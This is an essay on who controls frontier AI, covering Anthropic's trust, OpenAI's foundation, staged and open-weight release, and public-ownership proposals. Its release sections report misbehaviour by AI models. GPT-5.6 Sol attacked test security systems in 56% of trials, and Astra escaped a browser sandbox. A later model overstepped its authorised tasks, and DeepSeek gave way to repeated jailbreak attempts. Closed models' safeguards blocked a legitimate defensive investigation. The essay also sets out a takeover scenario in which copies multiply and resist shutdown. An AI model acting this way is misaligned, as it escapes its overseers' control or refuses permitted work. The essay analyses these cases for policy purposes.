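The trust's control of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. The board's safety and risk committee has two members: the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Both have experience running large organisations,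 but neither made a career in AI safety. thezvi thinks the trust itself looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

Public investors add a different kind of pressure, even though they cannot outvote anybody. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, expected about $79 billion more from the public share sale, and raised $26 billion by selling shares privately to six technology companies. It could therefore afford to delay a model for some months. But its commitments are nearly four times that total, and unless it could renegotiate them, a long halt would endanger the company.

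Dario Amodei drew the opposite conclusion on the day of the listing. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he said the new money strengthened the company's resolve, and that Anthropic would take as long as necessary over training and deployment and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". He is right that a company with large reserves can resist pressure more easily than a poor one. But his promise gives the trust no new right, and a later chief executive could break it.

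The trust should become stronger as the founders leave. Their Class F share eventually expires, along with the employees' shares. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, though he thinks this will happen well after Anthropic expects AI to have transformed the world. The Standard reports that the board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover. If someone indifferent to the mission ever came to hold Class T stock, the directors would still have to respect the company's public benefit purpose.

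That last protection is modest. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit, and courts give wide latitude to directors who are informed and have no conflict of interest. The listing made such a suit easier to bring, though. Shareholders of a private company need 2% of its stock to sue, which would cost about $22 billion at Anthropic's offer price, while shareholders of a listed company need only $2 million worth.

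### How the three bodies compare

| | DeepMind's ethics board | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal instrument | A reported contract with Google | Rights over the company's board, backed by commitments to two states | A special class of stock and a trust agreement |
| Who chooses the members | Unknown, though the founders reportedly sat on it | The existing directors | Anthropic at first, now the existing trustees |
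| Powers it would use | Control of core AGI technology | Choice of directors, and a veto over releases | Choice of four of the seven directors |
| Event that starts its power | The creation of AGI | None | None |
| Who outside the body could enforce its role | Probably only DeepMind and Google | State attorneys general | The company and some shareholders |
| Who could weaken it | Unknown | Its own directors, with the states watching | The founders and employees together |
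| Result so far | Google kept control | Staff and Microsoft defeated its main attempt to use its power | No public test |

OpenAI's foundation has the strongest powers on paper because it can block a single model. Anthropic's trust would have to work through directors, who might disagree with the trustees once elected. The trust is better protected from conflicts of interest, though, since its members do not run the company or profit from it. Combining the foundation's veto with the trust's financial independence would be better than either arrangement.

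A body with the power to take control would still need its own sources of information. OpenAI's directors learned of a major product from social media. Anthropic's trustees do not manage daily operations, so much of what they know about an unreleased model probably comes from the executives they may need to overrule. OpenAI and Anthropic have both agreed to accept embedded evaluators, like the four organisations in OpenAI's pilot. If those evaluators also reported directly to the trustees, executives could no longer decide what the trustees hear about a model's faults. The trustees would need a few technical staff to understand the reports.

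The power to rewrite the rules is harder to fix. DeepMind's case shows that a private contract helps little if its parties can let it lapse without telling anyone. The most effective safeguard so far came from outside a company, when two attorneys general objected to OpenAI's plan to end the nonprofit's control. Anthropic could get similar protection by requiring the consent of a court or public official for any change to the trust. Investors would dislike this because they could no longer rescue the company from incompetent trustees.

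### The case for trustees

The best argument for these bodies is that they can act quickly. Five trustees can meet on the day a model escapes from a test environment, while a legislature might take months to agree on a response and a group of countries might take years. Trustees can also read confidential material, such as details of the weak points in a company's security, that would be dangerous to publish before a vote. And a company can appoint them now, before any government has enough skilled staff to judge a frontier model.

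These advantages apply mainly to stopping something, such as halting a release for a month, which trustees can do quickly and which leaves the final decision open. If trustees decide what values a superintelligence should have, they are choosing for billions of people who never appointed them, and the speed of their decision does little to justify leaving those people out. The villager in Azerbaijan whom Bostrom and colleagues describe has no more say over Anthropic's five trustees than over its seven founders.

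In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in one meeting, but they had no plan for keeping the staff or the computing power, and the decision did not last. Trustees who expect to use their powers would need such a plan in advance, including an acting chief executive, contracts that continue after a change of leadership, and an explanation to give employees on the first day.

In a staged handover, trustees would fit best as temporary holders of a power to stop. Their founding document could set a deadline for transferring their votes and name the public body that will receive them. None of the three companies has committed to this. Anthropic's arrangements give its trust more influence after the company's founders leave, and the trust's members will continue to choose their own successors.

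## Does releasing a model hand over control?

A developer can give up some control without appointing trustees by letting more people use its model. It usually does this through staged access, opening the model to larger and larger groups while keeping the weights. Some developers then publish the weights and can no longer decide who uses that model. Altman presented wide access as a way to spread power when he wrote that OpenAI wants to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". Whether wide access does spread power depends on what the developer can still take back.

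### GPT-2 and the idea of releasing in steps

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published the weights of only a small version. It published three larger versions over the next nine months, ending with the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

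Altman wrote in April 2026 that the concern about releasing GPT-2 was obviously "a misplaced worry" in retrospect. He added that it led OpenAI to iterative deployment, its strategy of releasing each new level of capability so that society can adapt before the next one. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but OpenAI could not have known that beforehand, and caution delayed the full model by only nine months. The case is also a poor guide to later models, because GPT-2 could only write text, which people could already do without it, while some models of 2026 can break into well-protected computers.

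### The steps from internal use to open weights

Developers sometimes skip or combine steps, but most releases follow some part of this sequence.

| Step | What users gain | What the developer can still withdraw | Evidence for going further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing directly | Everything | Tests of dangerous abilities and of security |
| Selected testers | A chance to try the model and report faults | All access | Faults that testers find, and whether fixes work |
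| Restricted partners | The strongest functions, for an approved purpose | All access, but not what partners have learned | Vetting of partners, and the results of their work |
| Paid access | General use under the developer's terms | Accounts, functions or the whole model, subject to contracts | Attempts to get around the safeguards |
| Wider access with safeguards | General use for almost anyone | The same, though more people now depend on the model | Records of misuse and of wrongly blocked requests |
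| Published weights | A copy to run, change and keep | Only the developer's own hosted service | Tests with the safeguards removed, and comparison with models already public |

### Claude Mythos Preview: restricted partners

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large technology and cybersecurity companies a preview of Claude Mythos, its most advanced model at the time, under a programme called Project Glasswing (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic feared that a public release would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely, and wanted these companies to find and repair weaknesses in critical systems first.

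The evidence for holding the model back was the thousands of serious flaws it had already found, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted Anthropic's reasoning that the software industry needed time to prepare. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic also published 244 pages on the model's abilities and risks, its first such document for a model it was not selling. Outsiders could read the results, but only the partners could try the model.

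The partners had more freedom than ordinary customers. According to *Project Glasswing*, a set of notes on Anthropic's document, automated monitoring checked for misuse but did not block the partners' requests. Anthropic relied on choosing trustworthy partners and could close their accounts. Partners would still know about any flaws they had already discovered, so even this small release had effects that Anthropic could not reverse.

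Piracy Monitor's *AI Platforms* quotes an announcement in which Anthropic wrote that defending the world's computer systems "might take years", while AI would probably advance substantially within months. A head start of a few months is therefore enough to repair the worst flaws but not to finish defending those systems. Anthropic also decided who got that head start, so a hospital outside the programme had to hope that one of the partners would repair the software it used.

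OpenAI took a similar step in May, when it offered a less restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to approved defenders of critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026).

### GPT-6 Astra: general release with some functions held back

OpenAI separated its next flagship model, Astra, from its most dangerous uses. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, then still an internal model. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had them, and two days later it began a general release.

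OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classes a model as "critical" if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks with no human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a browser's protective barrier and ran commands on the computer underneath.

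OpenAI justified the release with tests of two dangers:

- **Misuse by people.** Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.
- **Unauthorised action by the model.** OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks and left tempting ways to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

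A refusal rate of 91.5% still lets 8.5% of these requests through. If attempts succeeded independently, an attacker who made ten would have about a 60% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other protections. Automated classifiers screen requests, the company applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, and a team responds to newly discovered tricks at any hour. All of these require OpenAI to run the model itself.

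OpenAI released Astra to ordinary customers without its most advanced hacking functions. It gave those first to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI sees sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue. Restricting the functions reduces the risk of misuse and also lets OpenAI sell them separately, so its decisions about who qualifies are partly commercial.

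OpenAI also kept the power to interrupt customers' work. Monitors check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task that looks unauthorised. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that a business runs through its own software simply stops. OpenAI warned that the monitors would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

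Paying for Astra therefore gives a customer a lot of useful capability but almost no control. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests it cited, decided the results were good enough and chose who would get the rest. The evidence also covered only one version of the model. OpenAI shelved the next version before the end of the month because it went beyond its authorised tasks.

### Why nobody can undo publication

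Some of a model's safeguards, such as classifiers, monitoring and account bans, operate on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a copy running elsewhere. The model also learns in training to refuse some requests. That behavior is part of the weights, so a copy keeps it, but anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

Retraining a model to remove its safeguards costs far less than building one. *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, puts the cost for Meta's Llama 2 at about $200 in server fees. Sometimes no retraining is needed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after the testers asked again a few times. A company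 hosting a model could notice the repeated attempts and close the account, but nobody monitors a private copy.

The developer can publish a safer version later, but users can keep running the old one. This permanence is also one of the main benefits of open weights. AISI points out that users get a dependable model that no provider can change or withdraw, and that they can run it without sending their data to anyone. The developer cannot limit these benefits to honest users, so criminals get them too.

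The Chinese company Z.ai went through several of the steps within weeks. On 14 August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3 but delayed publishing the weights by two weeks because the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners got access in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the model once the weights were public. It then published them under a licence that allows almost any use.

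Two weeks is long enough to find some faults, but far too short to repair the world's software. Safety tests before publication also measure the model as it is, but other people can make it more capable afterwards. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's page for the model, attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model, and that training more than doubled its scores for exploiting flaws. Z.ai had not expected hacking ability to grow so fast. A skilled group with enough computing power could attempt the same with any published model, so a developer would have to test how capable its model might become with further training.

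### How long can a developer decide alone?

A developer that never publishes its weights can still lose exclusive access to a capability when someone else publishes a similar model. Several measurements show how long this takes.

| Measurement | Open models | Delay behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, January to May 2026 | The best available on each day | four months on average |
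| AISI's short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | four and five months |
| AISI's simulated attack on a company network | GLM-5.2 | just under seven months |
| Epoch AI's hacking index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | six to seven months |

Epoch AI measured how far open models lag on the general index by taking the best open model on each day and finding the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. Open models were on average four months, or eight points, behind. The lag would be six months if an open model had to score higher than the closed model to count as caught up. Epoch AI thinks the true lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies do not release all their best closed models.

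AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, ranging from work a data analyst could do to work that needs deep expertise, and on a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In the longer attack, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro did much worse in the attack than GLM-5.2, and worse than a closed model released seven months before it. For most of 2025, AISI had measured open models as six to ten months behind closed ones, so open models seemed to be catching up, although the later figure in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is near the top of AISI's new range. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so its results are better evidence of how the models rank than of how well they would do against a well-guarded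 company.

At these rates, a developer has about four to seven months in which it alone can decide whether the public gets a given level of capability. For Mythos Preview, that period would have ended between August and November 2026. AISI cautions, however, that its figures cannot be used to predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was better in August than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws, though it trailed both at exploiting them.

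The delay also matters for a slower handover. If a public body spent 18 months taking custody of one closed model, open models would probably match that model long before the body had finished. The body would then be guarding abilities that anyone could get by downloading an open model.

A developer's caution can still be useful even if the delay is short. AISI describes the delay as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can repair systems. How long it lasts depends on other companies, which have their own reasons to publish or not.

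DeepSeek, whose open models have competed with American ones since January 2025, announced in December 2026 that it might withhold its most capable weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reported the policy, and Inc. Russia describes three levels. DeepSeek assigns them separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control:

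- **L1:** the model is weaker than the best open models in that area. DeepSeek can publish it after standard checks.
- **L2:** it equals or beats the best open models but is weaker than the best closed ones. Publication needs a further risk assessment and approval from an internal ethics committee, and may happen in stages.
- **L3:** it equals or beats the best closed models in at least one area. DeepSeek must show an adequate margin of safety, or else delay the release, replace the model or limit some of its abilities.

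These levels are relative to what competitors have done. If Z.ai published a more dangerous model, a DeepSeek model at L2 could drop to L1 without becoming any safer. This is partly reasonable, because a dangerous model adds less harm when another is already public. But if every company reasons this way, each release can justify the next, and the danger keeps rising even though no single company has taken a large step.

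DeepSeek decides whether to offer a model on its website separately from whether to release its weights, so it could sell access to a model while withholding the weights. If other Chinese companies adopted similar rules, or the Chinese government imposed them, developers of closed models would keep exclusive control for longer. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability" in a July 2026 speech, and concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance them.

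### The case for open release

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gave defenders of open models their best example. OpenAI's agents had broken in, and Hugging Face tried to use closed American frontier models to investigate. Axios reports that the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead. Hugging Face could defend itself only because it had a model it could use without anyone's permission.

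Better programmes for approved defenders would remove part of this problem. In August OpenAI offered vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol, after many had complained of refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). But a small organisation under attack may not have applied beforehand, and the developer can still turn it down.

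The broader argument for open models is political. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for them. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, published in November 2026, defends open models on grounds of liberty. It argues that closed and open models both raise security concerns, but that the greater danger at present is that a government will favour one kind and restrict how the industry develops. Models that people can run themselves also make it harder for a government to cut off access to information or services.

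Cost also matters, because people gain little from a model they cannot afford to use. AISI estimated that one full attempt at its simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open models. Companies that can switch in this way depend less on any one developer's prices and rules.

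Outsiders can also examine open weights directly. AISI's researchers need them for some safety work, and flaws that everyone can see are easier to report. Most open developers keep their training data and code secret, which limits this scrutiny.

### The case against it

Cheap access to a model can also make attacks cheap. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. Anthropic has also described GLM-5.3 as a major cyberattack risk, though the company competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers distrust open models.

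Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic also quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Both could be right about different victims. Hugging Face has skilled engineers who can start using a new model during an attack, while a small hospital may take months to install an ordinary update.

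The AI Frontiers commentary goes further and calls the release of AGI potentially "one of the most irresponsible actions in history". It defines AGI as a system that performs most tasks as well as a human expert and works unsupervised. The argument has four steps:

1. Somebody will soon remove the safeguards from any AGI whose weights are public.
2. Criminals, terrorists and hostile states will then have expertise that only advanced countries have now. Those countries will gain little, since they already have the experts.
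3. Some copies will act for themselves. They could earn money, rent servers, multiply and improve their own design, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and ability.
4. People will be unable to switch the copies off, and AI will replace them as the dominant power on Earth.

Experience with existing models supports the first step well. The second is weaker for cybersecurity, where defenders have gained a lot. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws. The second step is more convincing for biological weapons, because a country cannot repair its citizens' bodies as it repairs software. The third step is the most speculative, since it assumes that AI systems would pursue resources for themselves and that other AI systems would fail to stop them. But when nobody can reverse a release, even a small chance of the fourth step would outweigh the savings that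 Revolut made.

It is possible to agree with both the Cato Institute, which defends the open models of 2026, and AI Frontiers, which opposes publishing a future AGI. It is hard to know when to stop publishing, because a developer can justify each new model as a small step beyond the last and may recognise the dangerous step only afterwards. Z.ai, for example, was surprised by the abilities of its own model. The AI Frontiers commentary calls for a collective decision about whether to build AGI at all, rather than for companies to keep AGI for themselves, and warns that a stolen or leaked model would be as dangerous as a published one.

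### Which powers pass

Staged access transfers none of a developer's powers except control over the few settings that users may change. It spreads the benefits of a model and gives outsiders experience they would need to govern it. Publishing a model transfers most of the developer's powers over that model, but none over its successor.

Hardware limits how many people can use these powers directly. GLM-5.3 consists of 320 billion numbers. At one byte each, they fill 320 gigabytes of memory, about ten times what a high-end gaming graphics card holds, so most people would depend on a hosting company to run the model.

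Publishing a model can also help competitors build their own models and catch up, which takes less computing power than leading. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Five months later, DeepSeek's V3.2 scored within a point of Grok 4 on the index, after training with roughly 1/120 as many calculations. Training on that scale is still far beyond an individual or a small organisation, so open release spreads power mainly among companies, and the public has no vote on what they build next.

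A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up its own control over the model and also prevents anyone else from ever exercising that control on the public's behalf. A government or citizens' assembly that later gained authority over releases could restrict future models, but it could not recall one whose weights were already public.

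## Could the public gain control by owning shares?

Releasing a model's weights gives outsiders that model but no say over the next one. A shareholder has a claim on every model the company will train, and perhaps a vote on who runs the company. Since 2020, researchers, a senator and OpenAI have proposed giving the public a financial stake in advanced AI. Their plans differ mainly in how many votes the public would get.

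### Profits and votes

An ordinary share combines a claim on profits with a vote. The owner makes money when the company pays a dividend, or by selling the share at a higher price. Shareholders elect the board and vote on mergers and changes to the company's charter. Managers, not shareholders, decide whether to release a model, but the directors can overrule or dismiss them. A shareholder who wants to stop a release therefore needs enough votes to elect directors who will stop it.

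Companies can sell rights to profits and votes in different proportions. Bostrom gives the example of three classes of share with the same claim on profits but one, ten or a thousand votes each. Suppose a company has a billion ordinary shares with one vote each, and its founders hold two million special shares with a thousand votes each. The founders own 0.2% of the company but have two thirds of the votes. A public fund's voting power therefore depends on which class of shares it receives.

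| What the public fund receives | Its share of profits | Its share of votes | Founders' share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the company, in new shares without votes | 5% | 0% | 67% |
| 5% of the company, in existing ordinary shares | 5% | 1.7% | 67% |
| Half of the ordinary shares | 49.9% | 17% | 67% |
| New shares equal to half of every class | 50% | 50% | 33% |

With half of the ordinary shares, the fund would own almost half the company, but the founders would have four times as many votes as the fund and could outvote all the other shareholders together. Even if the fund had half of all votes, a trust like Anthropic's could limit its control. If the trust alone chose four of seven directors, the fund could win at most three seats.

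### A share of the profits

Under the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford proposed in 2020, an AI company would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous, for example more than 1% of the world's economic output, a threshold now above $1 trillion a year. The promise costs little when it is signed because the company will probably never earn that much, so companies should be most willing to sign before anyone knows which of them will win. The public would receive money but no votes or other influence over how the company earns it.

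OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in an April 2026 policy paper, and this fund could start much sooner. It would invest in AI developers and in companies that use AI, and pay the returns to citizens. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, OpenAI might donate between 1% and 5% of its own stock to start the fund, so taxpayers would pay nothing.

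Altman first raised the idea with the Trump administration in 2025, according to Engadget's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*. On 2 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the government a 5% stake and wanted other leading American developers to do the same. The shares would go into a body similar to the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests that state's oil wealth, according to *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026). The plan might need an act of Congress. Anthropic was reportedly not part of the talks.

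Officials disagreed about what to do with the shares. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, a government scheme of investment accounts for children. *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a report for Congress by the Congressional Research Service, notes that the White House had published no details by July. The government does not appear to have completed a deal with any developer by early December.

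A public stake in an AI developer could be worth a large sum to a government but little to each citizen. If investors value a developer at $1.4 trillion, a 5% stake is worth $70 billion, or about $200 for each of the roughly 340 million US residents. A fund that paid out 5% of that value each year would send each person about $10 annually. With the same stake in five developers of that size, the payment would be about $50.

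Even $10 requires cash that some developers do not have. OpenAI spent $2.22 for every dollar it earned in the first quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI*. A company losing money has no profits to distribute, so the fund would have to sell shares to pay anyone.

If the donated shares had no votes, the stake would transfer no control. Shares with ordinary votes would add little control at OpenAI, where the nonprofit foundation appoints every director. The fund might have some influence as a large investor, but the administration already has more than that without owning shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. Ziady reports that government scrutiny had delayed new models from both companies, and that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners.

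### Selling votes to the world

Bostrom's open global investment model would let people and governments anywhere buy votes as well as profits. It has five elements:

- wide international share ownership
- protection against governments seizing the company
- stronger corporate governance than large companies normally have
- government rules for responsible AI development, or a partnership between company and state
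- further international agreements, as far as countries want them and can reach them

His most detailed example is a publicly traded American company called AGI Corp. Anyone may buy shares that carry one vote each. Only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI may buy shares with more votes, and the most powerful class could go to founders and other key parties. Even rival countries may invest, up to a limit of perhaps 20% each. Ideally, charities that work for all of humanity would own a significant part. The US government could still block an unsafe product, or stop work on stronger models until the company met its safety standards.

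The main advantage of share ownership is speed, because stock exchanges, company law and property rights already exist, while Bostrom expects a new international agency to take years or decades. Private investors would supply the money instead of governments. Developers would also resist less, since their owners would rather sell shares than lose the company. If advanced AI is only a few years away, these are serious advantages over a state project or treaty that does not yet exist.

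Bostrom wrote in 2025 that the existing situation was already close to his model. Anthropic's stock market listing brought it closer in one respect, by letting many more people own part of the company. But the listing has spread Anthropic's profits much more widely than its control.

One objection is that rich people would have most of the votes. Bostrom replies that the alternatives are worse for most of the world. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. A nationalised American project would have about 0.96 even if every American had equal influence, because everybody else would have none. He adds that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people too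 poor to invest, and decide democratically how to vote.

That comparison assumes that votes are proportional to investment. Suppose seven founders hold half the votes, while other investors hold the rest in the same pattern as worldwide share ownership. The coefficient for votes would then be about 0.95 to 0.96, hardly better than the national project's. The model would keep the advantage Bostrom claims for it only if founders' shares were strictly limited, but his example allows founders a thousand votes per share.

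Small investors also tend to own shares through funds whose managers vote on their behalf. Bostrom cites an estimate that three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about 25% of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies. He compares them to elected politicians, who also act for many people. But voters can remove a politician, whereas a saver who dislikes how a fund votes can usually only move their money, which gives up any influence over the company.

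Shareholders may also care more about profit than safety. Bostrom answers that they have to live in the world their company creates, so they would consider more than the share price. He adds that a public benefit corporation can put its mission ahead of profit, and that governments can forbid dangerous products whatever the shareholders want. The argument that shareholders have to live with the results works for a disaster that would hurt them too, provided they believe the danger is real. It works less well for harms to other people. An investor in London may gain from software that puts clerks in Manila out of work, and the clerks probably own no shares.

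The host country's power is harder to limit. AGI Corp would operate under American law, and Bostrom acknowledges that the United States might stop it from selling its best systems abroad. A French investor could then receive dividends from a model that nobody in France was allowed to use. Other governments would have some leverage. They could vote their shares, regulate the company's products in their own markets, or bargain through diplomacy. They could also sue the company if it violated its public mission, or seize data centres on their territory if the United States broke its promises.

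For this reason Bostrom suggests spreading data centres, and possibly model weights, across several countries. That would make it harder for any government to take everything, but it would also give thieves more places to attack. Foreign owners might still accept the risk of theft rather than rely on American goodwill alone. Spreading the assets would help deter a seizure but couldn't rule one out, and a government convinced that AGI was about to decide the balance of power might go ahead anyway.

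Officials may also need to respond to rapid progress faster than they can write regulations. Bostrom suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, or government representatives inside the company. This would help officials act in time, but it would also give the host country influence that foreign shareholders lack. He intends the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence and expects people to need different institutions afterwards. But shares have no end date, and their owners would resist losing them, so early investors could keep their influence long after that period.

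### The 50% stake

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026, would transfer far more control than OpenAI's plan. Large AI companies would pay a one-time tax in stock, each issuing enough new shares to give a public fund half of the company. The bill covers companies that receive more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and related equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. A company with other businesses, such as Google, would have to separate its AI business within 90 days.

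A company could not shrink the fund's half by creating more stock. Whenever it issued new shares, even to employees, it would owe the fund a matching number. The fund would also receive half of every class of share, including founders' special shares. In the example company with a billion ordinary shares, this would cut the founders' votes from 67% to 33%.

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the fund's votes. It would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It would place as many representatives on each company's board as the fund's shares allowed. These directors could pursue the commission's goals even when that cost the company money, and shareholders could not sue them for it. They could therefore vote to delay a profitable model solely for public safety.

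*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, puts the fund's initial value at about $7 trillion. Paying out 5% of that each year would give Americans $350 billion, or just over $1,000 each. Under the bill, Congress could also spend the money on health care, education and housing.

The fund might struggle to pay that much and keep its votes. AI companies that spend everything on growth pay small dividends or none. If the fund sold 5% of its shares each year to raise cash, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years. The bill says that payments do not require the fund to sell shares, but does not explain where else the money would come from if dividends fell short. The fund's directors could press for larger dividends, but that would leave the companies less money for computing power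 and safety research.

### Would half be enough?

A shareholder with exactly half of the votes can block any proposal that needs a majority, but cannot pass one if every other shareholder votes against it. In practice, some shareholders rarely vote, so half may be enough to pass a proposal.

Sanders promised in his opinion article *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the government would have equal representation on each board. But the U.S. Senate bill guarantees only as many seats as the fund's shares entitle it to. At OpenAI, that number would depend on the legal form of the foundation's right to appoint directors. If the right came with a class of stock, the fund would receive half of that class. If it came from another legal arrangement, the fund might own half of OpenAI without being able to choose any directors.

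Anthropic would be different because both its founders and its trust hold their power through shares. On a literal reading of the bill, Anthropic would have to issue a second Class F share to the fund and double its Class T stock. The founders would lose half of their special votes, and the trust would lose its exclusive right to choose four directors. If the trust and the commission disagreed about those seats, neither could fill them alone, and the sitting directors would probably stay. The bill would thus weaken both the founders and the trust, which is meant to restrain the company.

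The commission might also be unable to slow the whole industry, even though it would own half of every leading developer and Sanders wants the American people to have "the ability to slow it down". His bill forbids the commission to use its votes in a way that coordinates how rival companies compete. That rule protects customers from a cartel, but it could also stop the commission from imposing the same pause on Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at once. A pause at only one company would let the other two pull ahead. A narrow exception for safety measures would solve this problem.

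The bill also would not fully protect the commission from party politics. The president would appoint its members from lists made by the leaders of the two chambers of Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four of the seven could belong to one party. But the minority party would get no list, so a party that held the presidency and both chambers could choose all seven members, including four of its own. Members would serve for five years, and a president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. These rules would prevent a party from taking over the commission immediately, but one that stayed in power for five years could replace every member.

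The bill has made little progress. According to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and in August he was still its only sponsor. Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027, though Sanders could reintroduce it. The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge such a law as unconstitutional. They would probably argue that the tax takes private property without compensation.

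### Owner, customer and regulator

If the US government owned shares in AI developers, it would also be buying their products for its armed forces and offices and deciding whether their models are safe to release. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, quoted in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, compares the government to a referee who has a stake in the teams. It might favour companies it partly owns over their competitors.

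The government might also regulate all AI companies too lightly. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that owning shares would give the government a financial reason to help AI companies grow. Under the Sanders plan, a safety rule that lowered share prices by 10% would cut the fund by $700 billion and each American's yearly payment by about $100. Voters who rely on that payment might oppose a pause they would otherwise support. Bostrom counts on much the same self-interest among shareholders to protect companies from seizure.

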